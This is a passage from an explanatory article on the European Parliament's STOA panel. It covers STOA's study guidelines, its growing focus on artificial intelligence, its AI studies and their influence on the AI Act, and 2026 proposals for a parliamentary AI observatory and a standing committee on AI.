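STOA's staff had meanwhile drafted guidelines, and Ehler described the state of the debate to the panel on 14 December. Everyone agreed that the process needed to be clearer. Staff also thought that STOA should publish any document that panel members received in connection with a presentation, a rule that might have made EFPIA's comments public.

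Members disagreed about the purpose of their questions. Some thought they should ask only political questions, which would help them as policymakers, and leave the academic work alone. Others wanted to ask questions to improve a study's quality, and noted that they could already request a peer review. The panel also had to decide whether it should have a say in when a study was ready, and whether the member responsible for a study should be involved before its presentation.

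The panel endorsed the guidelines for conducting and publishing studies on 18 January 2024. Before it did so, Marc Angel, a Socialist from Luxembourg, summarised how they came about, and members discussed open questions from Lina Gálvez. STOA's minutes list ten of the 27 members as present and do not reproduce what the panel agreed. Adopting guidelines was quicker than changing the STOA Rules, which the panel cannot do itself.

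The panel's next meetings give some idea of the new practice. On 29 February 2024 Brigida Blasi presented a study of how the EU's research programme protects academic freedom. The panel asked the secretariat to send her the members' written questions and then finalise the study for publication. Members could therefore still question an author before publication, but it was the panel that instructed the secretariat, at a minuted meeting. For another study that day, on the research programme's overall strategy, the panel told the secretariat to go ahead without sending any questions.

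## How the work moved toward digital technology and artificial intelligence

According to the European Parliament, Article 1 of the STOA Rules covers the impact of "new technologies" in general. STOA's formal mission does not mention artificial intelligence, and when the Parliament's Bureau rewrote the Rules in 2019, it added the dialogue with journalists but nothing about AI. The mission was already broad enough to include both robots and forest fires, so the panel could change STOA's direction by approving different projects.

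STOA had worked on the information society in 1995 and on electronic surveillance soon afterwards. But in the parliamentary term from 2014 to 2019, digital technology was still only one of the panel's five priority areas, alongside transport and energy, natural resources, health and the life sciences, and science policy.

### Cyber-physical systems and the robotics resolution

STOA's first large study of robots and AI was *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems*, published in June 2016. Cyber-physical systems are networks of computers and machines that sense the physical world and act on it, such as care robots or self-driving vehicles. This foresight study looked ahead to 2050 in seven fields, including healthcare, farming, manufacturing and transport. Its scenarios paid particular attention to "soft impacts", which are hard-to-measure effects on habits, relationships and values. The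 study used these scenarios to identify EU legislation that the Parliament might need to revise.

At the same time, Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, was drafting a report on robotics for the Parliament's legal affairs committee. The full Parliament adopted the resulting resolution in February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to EU Reporter. MEPs proposed a voluntary code of ethics for robotics researchers and designers. They also asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI that would give public authorities technical, ethical and regulatory expertise. The Commission could refuse these requests but had to give reasons, and it did not create the agency.

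The resolution's preamble cites STOA's study, so the committee knew about it and considered it relevant, but the citation does not show that the study changed the committee's mind. Delvaux's first draft was dated 31 May 2016, shortly before the study came out. The committee may have seen earlier results, but the published study could only have affected later versions.

### A new name and new priorities

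The October 2018 amendment renamed STOA the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, and the new name appeared on its studies from 2019. The new name does not mention AI or digital technology. It replaced a description of STOA's method, assessing options, with a reference to the future, which suits the foresight work STOA had taken up in 2014. *STOA and the OECD Global Parliamentary Network join forces* (García Higuera, 2020), a December 2020 post on the Parliament's research blog, still called it the "Science and Technology Options (STOA) Panel".

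On 13 February 2020 the panel adopted three thematic priorities. "Artificial intelligence and other disruptive technologies" came first, followed by the Green Deal, the EU's climate and environment programme, and then quality of life. The panel also added four broader headings that could apply to a project on any theme: innovation policy, social and ethical challenges, economic challenges, and legal challenges.

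Six days later the Commission published a white paper on how the EU might regulate AI. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised AI legislation the previous summer, so the panel had good reason to expect the subject to reach the committees soon. Since the 1990s STOA had prioritized projects relevant to legislation, and the new list continued that practice.

On 24 November 2022 the panel decided to concentrate further on three topics: public health and quality of life, climate change and the Green Deal, and "Digitalisation & AI". OpenAI released ChatGPT six days later, so the panel had made AI a priority before chatbots drew wide public attention to it.

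The panel "encouraged" MEPs to fit their proposals to the priorities in these lists, but the lists do not show how much of STOA's work was about AI. Plenty of its work in the following years was on other subjects, including hydrogen, medicines and academic freedom.

### The Centre for Artificial Intelligence

In 2020 STOA created the Centre for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI) for its AI work and gave it an international advisory board. The centre was meant to expand this work in cooperation with leading European and international organisations. Eva Kaili, then the panel's chair, expected it to promote public trust and help EU policymakers with future legislation.

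Its main partner was the Global Parliamentary Network of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The network brought together members of parliament from 42 countries. The OECD had created a parliamentary group on AI at their request after a meeting in October 2019. STOA's panel agreed to the partnership on 11 September 2020. The partners announced it on 2 December at an online meeting attended by 120 parliamentarians and more than 100 parliamentary staff.

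The meeting shows what STOA could offer beyond studies. García Higuera reports that Alexandra Geese, a German Green on the panel, spoke about bias and the lack of health data on women. Another panel member, Maria Manuel Leitão Marques, and the Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco presented the Parliament's work on an ethical framework for AI. Members of other parliaments could compare this with what their own countries were doing. The partners also planned joint communication projects and a "Legislative Observatory on AI".

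Meanwhile, the Parliament was creating a more political forum for the same subject. After British MEPs left in early 2020, it considered special committees on AI and on disinformation, Agence Europe reported. It set up the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) in June 2020, and the committee completed its work in 2022. AIDA's members could vote on recommendations in the Parliament's name, which STOA cannot do. Some people took part in both efforts. García del Blanco sat on AIDA, and AIDA's rapporteur, Axel Voss, also spoke at the December meeting.

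C4AI may no longer exist as a separate centre. In April 2026, *AI-related activities*, the introduction to AI on STOA's website, mentioned AIDA and cooperation through EPTA, but not C4AI or the OECD partnership. This is weak evidence of closure because the introduction is short, though a working centre created specifically for AI would be an odd omission. Kaili, its most prominent supporter, was no longer chair by 2023, and STOA could continue the same work without using the C4AI name.

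### What the AI studies proposed

*A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019), by Ansgar Koene and colleagues, asked how people could understand and challenge decisions made with the help of algorithms. Public authorities and companies were using such systems to allocate services or assess individuals, often without being able to explain the results. The researchers analysed the technical, social and legal problems, reviewed existing proposals for governing algorithms, and developed four policy options:

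- **Public awareness:** teach people how algorithms affect them, and support journalists and whistleblowers who investigate misuse.
- **Public-sector accountability:** require authorities to assess a system's likely harms, publish the assessment and let outsiders challenge it.
- **Regulation and liability:** create a regulator that classifies systems by risk and investigates suspected violations of rights, with stricter duties for more dangerous uses.
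- **International coordination:** establish a permanent global forum on the governance of algorithms.

The options could be combined. The public-sector option was the most concrete, because an authority would have to disclose a system's purpose and possible biases before using it, when the system is still fairly easy to change or abandon. Its obvious weakness was that an authority that wants to buy a system has an incentive to play down the harm it might do. To counter this, Koene and colleagues proposed access for outside researchers and a period of public comment.

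*The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence* (2020), by Giovanni Sartor and Francesca Lagioia, dealt with a narrower legal question. The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and to use no more than they need. These requirements seem to conflict with common ways of building AI, because developers of machine learning often want large datasets and discover new uses for them later.

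Sartor and Lagioia compared AI with the GDPR provision by provision. They concluded that organisations could comply with the GDPR when using AI, without major changes to the law. Reusing data to train a model, for example, can be compatible with the original purpose if safeguards prevent the results from being used against the individuals concerned. However, much of the GDPR consists of vague standards, which leave companies unsure what they may do and citizens unsure what they can demand.

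One of those uncertainties concerns explanations. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, but lawyers disagree about whether it entitles a person to an explanation of an individual decision. A recital in the law's non-binding introduction mentions such an explanation, but the binding article on automated decisions does not. Sartor and Lagioia recommended more detailed guidance from data protection authorities, a wide public debate on which uses of AI are acceptable, and easier collective legal action.

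STOA published *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* in July 2021, after the Commission had proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Mariëtte van Huijstee and colleagues, working for the ETAG consortium, studied realistic but fabricated video, audio and images. They grouped their policy options under five points where lawmakers could intervene: the technology, the creation of a deepfake, its circulation, the person it targets and the audience. They advised against regulating only the technology, since victims also need a way to get fakes removed and viewers need to be able to recognise them.

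### STOA's claim to have influenced the AI Act

The European Science-Media Hub, which is part of STOA, published a video and short text called *STOA's key work on artificial intelligence*. The hub says that STOA was "feeding the discussions" that prepared the AI Act. It also calls STOA's work "fundamental" in preparing the Parliament's discussions of five other laws, including the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The text gives no example of a clause or amendment that came from a study.

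Parliament and Commission documents at least link STOA's work to the AI Act. On 20 October 2020 the Parliament adopted García del Blanco's resolution asking the Commission to propose a law on the ethics of AI. The preamble cites several STOA publications, including the study by Koene and colleagues. When the Commission presented the AI Act in April 2021, its explanatory memorandum referred to the Parliament's October 2020 resolutions. STOA's work had therefore reached MEPs who were trying to shape the law before the Commission drafted it.

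That link does not show where each idea came from. Parliamentary resolutions often open with a long list of documents, and a study can appear there even if the drafters hardly used it. The AI Act places stricter duties on riskier uses of AI, much as Koene and colleagues had suggested, but the Commission had already set out a risk-based approach in its white paper of February 2020, and many other experts were recommending something similar.

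STOA is more likely to have influenced the Act's requirement that public bodies, and some private ones, assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. This duty was not in the Commission's proposal. MEPs added it in their position of June 2023, and a narrower version remained after negotiations with the Council. The requirement resembles the public-sector assessments in the 2019 study. But some of that study's authors had already promoted such assessments at the AI Now Institute in New York, and civil society groups were campaigning for them in Brussels. STOA could have helped bring the idea to MEPs' attention without being its source.

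The deepfake study supports STOA's claim less strongly. One of its options was to treat deepfake technology as high-risk, which the final Act generally does not do. The Act requires people to disclose deepfakes, but the Commission had already proposed a disclosure rule three months before the study appeared.

Citations also don't capture all of STOA's influence. Committee members may hear an argument at a STOA meeting and use it months later without naming a study, and Leitão Marques and Geese could use what they heard on the panel in their committee work. The evidence supports a modest version of the hub's claim, namely that STOA informed some of the MEPs who worked on AI legislation. It does not show that the AI Act would have been different without STOA.

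### Proposals for new AI bodies in 2026

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and STOA has since said that implementing it will require a major effort. STOA also contributed to EPTA's 2024 report on AI and democracy. But two proposals from 2026 would give much of the Parliament's future work on AI to new bodies.

The Greek EPP member Emmanouil Kefalogiannis proposed the first in March, in a draft report on the institutional aspects of AI for the constitutional affairs committee, *σχετικά με τις θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026). It called for a "European Parliament AI Observatory", a permanent unit of analysts in the Parliament's administration that would serve all committees. The unit would look for gaps and contradictions in EU legislation on AI, monitor AI systems used within the Parliament and help track AI's effects on elections. Kefalogiannis also wanted it to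 attend meetings of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where national authorities coordinate how they apply the AI Act.

In its *Invitation to the Inter-parliamentary Committee Meeting* of 14 April 2026, the constitutional affairs committee then asked national parliaments whether they needed closer cooperation on AI through such an observatory, and what information or joint analysis would help them most. STOA had planned its own "Legislative Observatory on AI" with the OECD less than six years earlier, partly for national parliaments.

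Kefalogiannis took care to avoid duplication with the Commission, whose AI Office enforces parts of the AI Act, but the draft does not mention STOA. According to the draft, the Parliament could create the observatory without extra money by drawing on existing expertise and services. Some of that expertise is in the EPRS, so the observatory could compete with STOA's secretariat for staff or be built partly from it.

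The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 12 November 2026 by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The adopted text kept the proposal for a budget-neutral observatory. EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) lists its tasks as evaluating AI laws after they take effect and analysing AI's impact on democracy and the balance between EU institutions. Neither article mentions a role for STOA. The vote supports the observatory politically, but the Parliament's leadership still has to create it.

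Forty-five MEPs made the other proposal in a letter to the Parliament's President, Roberta Metsola, and the leaders of the political groups. In *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in AI investment and infrastructure, and that the Parliament needed one committee to coordinate its response. They promised that the new committee would not displace the work of existing ones, and cited parliamentary committees in Canada and Australia as examples.

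Five Vice-Presidents signed the letter, including Victor Negrescu, who is responsible for STOA, but the panel's chair and two vice-chairs did not. The letter does not mention STOA, although its signatories wanted the committee to provide "systematic monitoring of technological developments".

| | STOA | AI observatory | Standing committee on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would do the work | A panel of MEPs, its secretariat and outside researchers | Parliament staff | MEPs, with a committee secretariat |
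| Subjects | All science and technology | AI, especially its effects on law, elections and institutions | AI and robotics |
| Main tasks | Studies, foresight, policy options and public events | Continuous analysis and evaluation of existing laws | Monitoring, oversight, strategy and updating of legislation |
| Political role | Advises, without taking a position on findings | Advises committees | Could adopt political positions |

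The observatory overlaps with STOA more than the committee does because, like STOA, it would supply expert analysis to committees. The observatory would suit questions that need a quick answer or constant attention, such as whether two AI laws contradict each other. STOA's contractors are better placed to study a technology that nobody has regulated yet. If the observatory focused on existing legislation, the two could divide the work sensibly, but its tasks also include AI's broader effects on democracy, which STOA already studies.

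A standing committee could turn research into political demands. It would be an obvious user of STOA's studies and would need its own seats on the panel. The signatories' other three aims (stronger oversight, a European strategy and timely changes to the law) require political decisions that STOA has no power to make.
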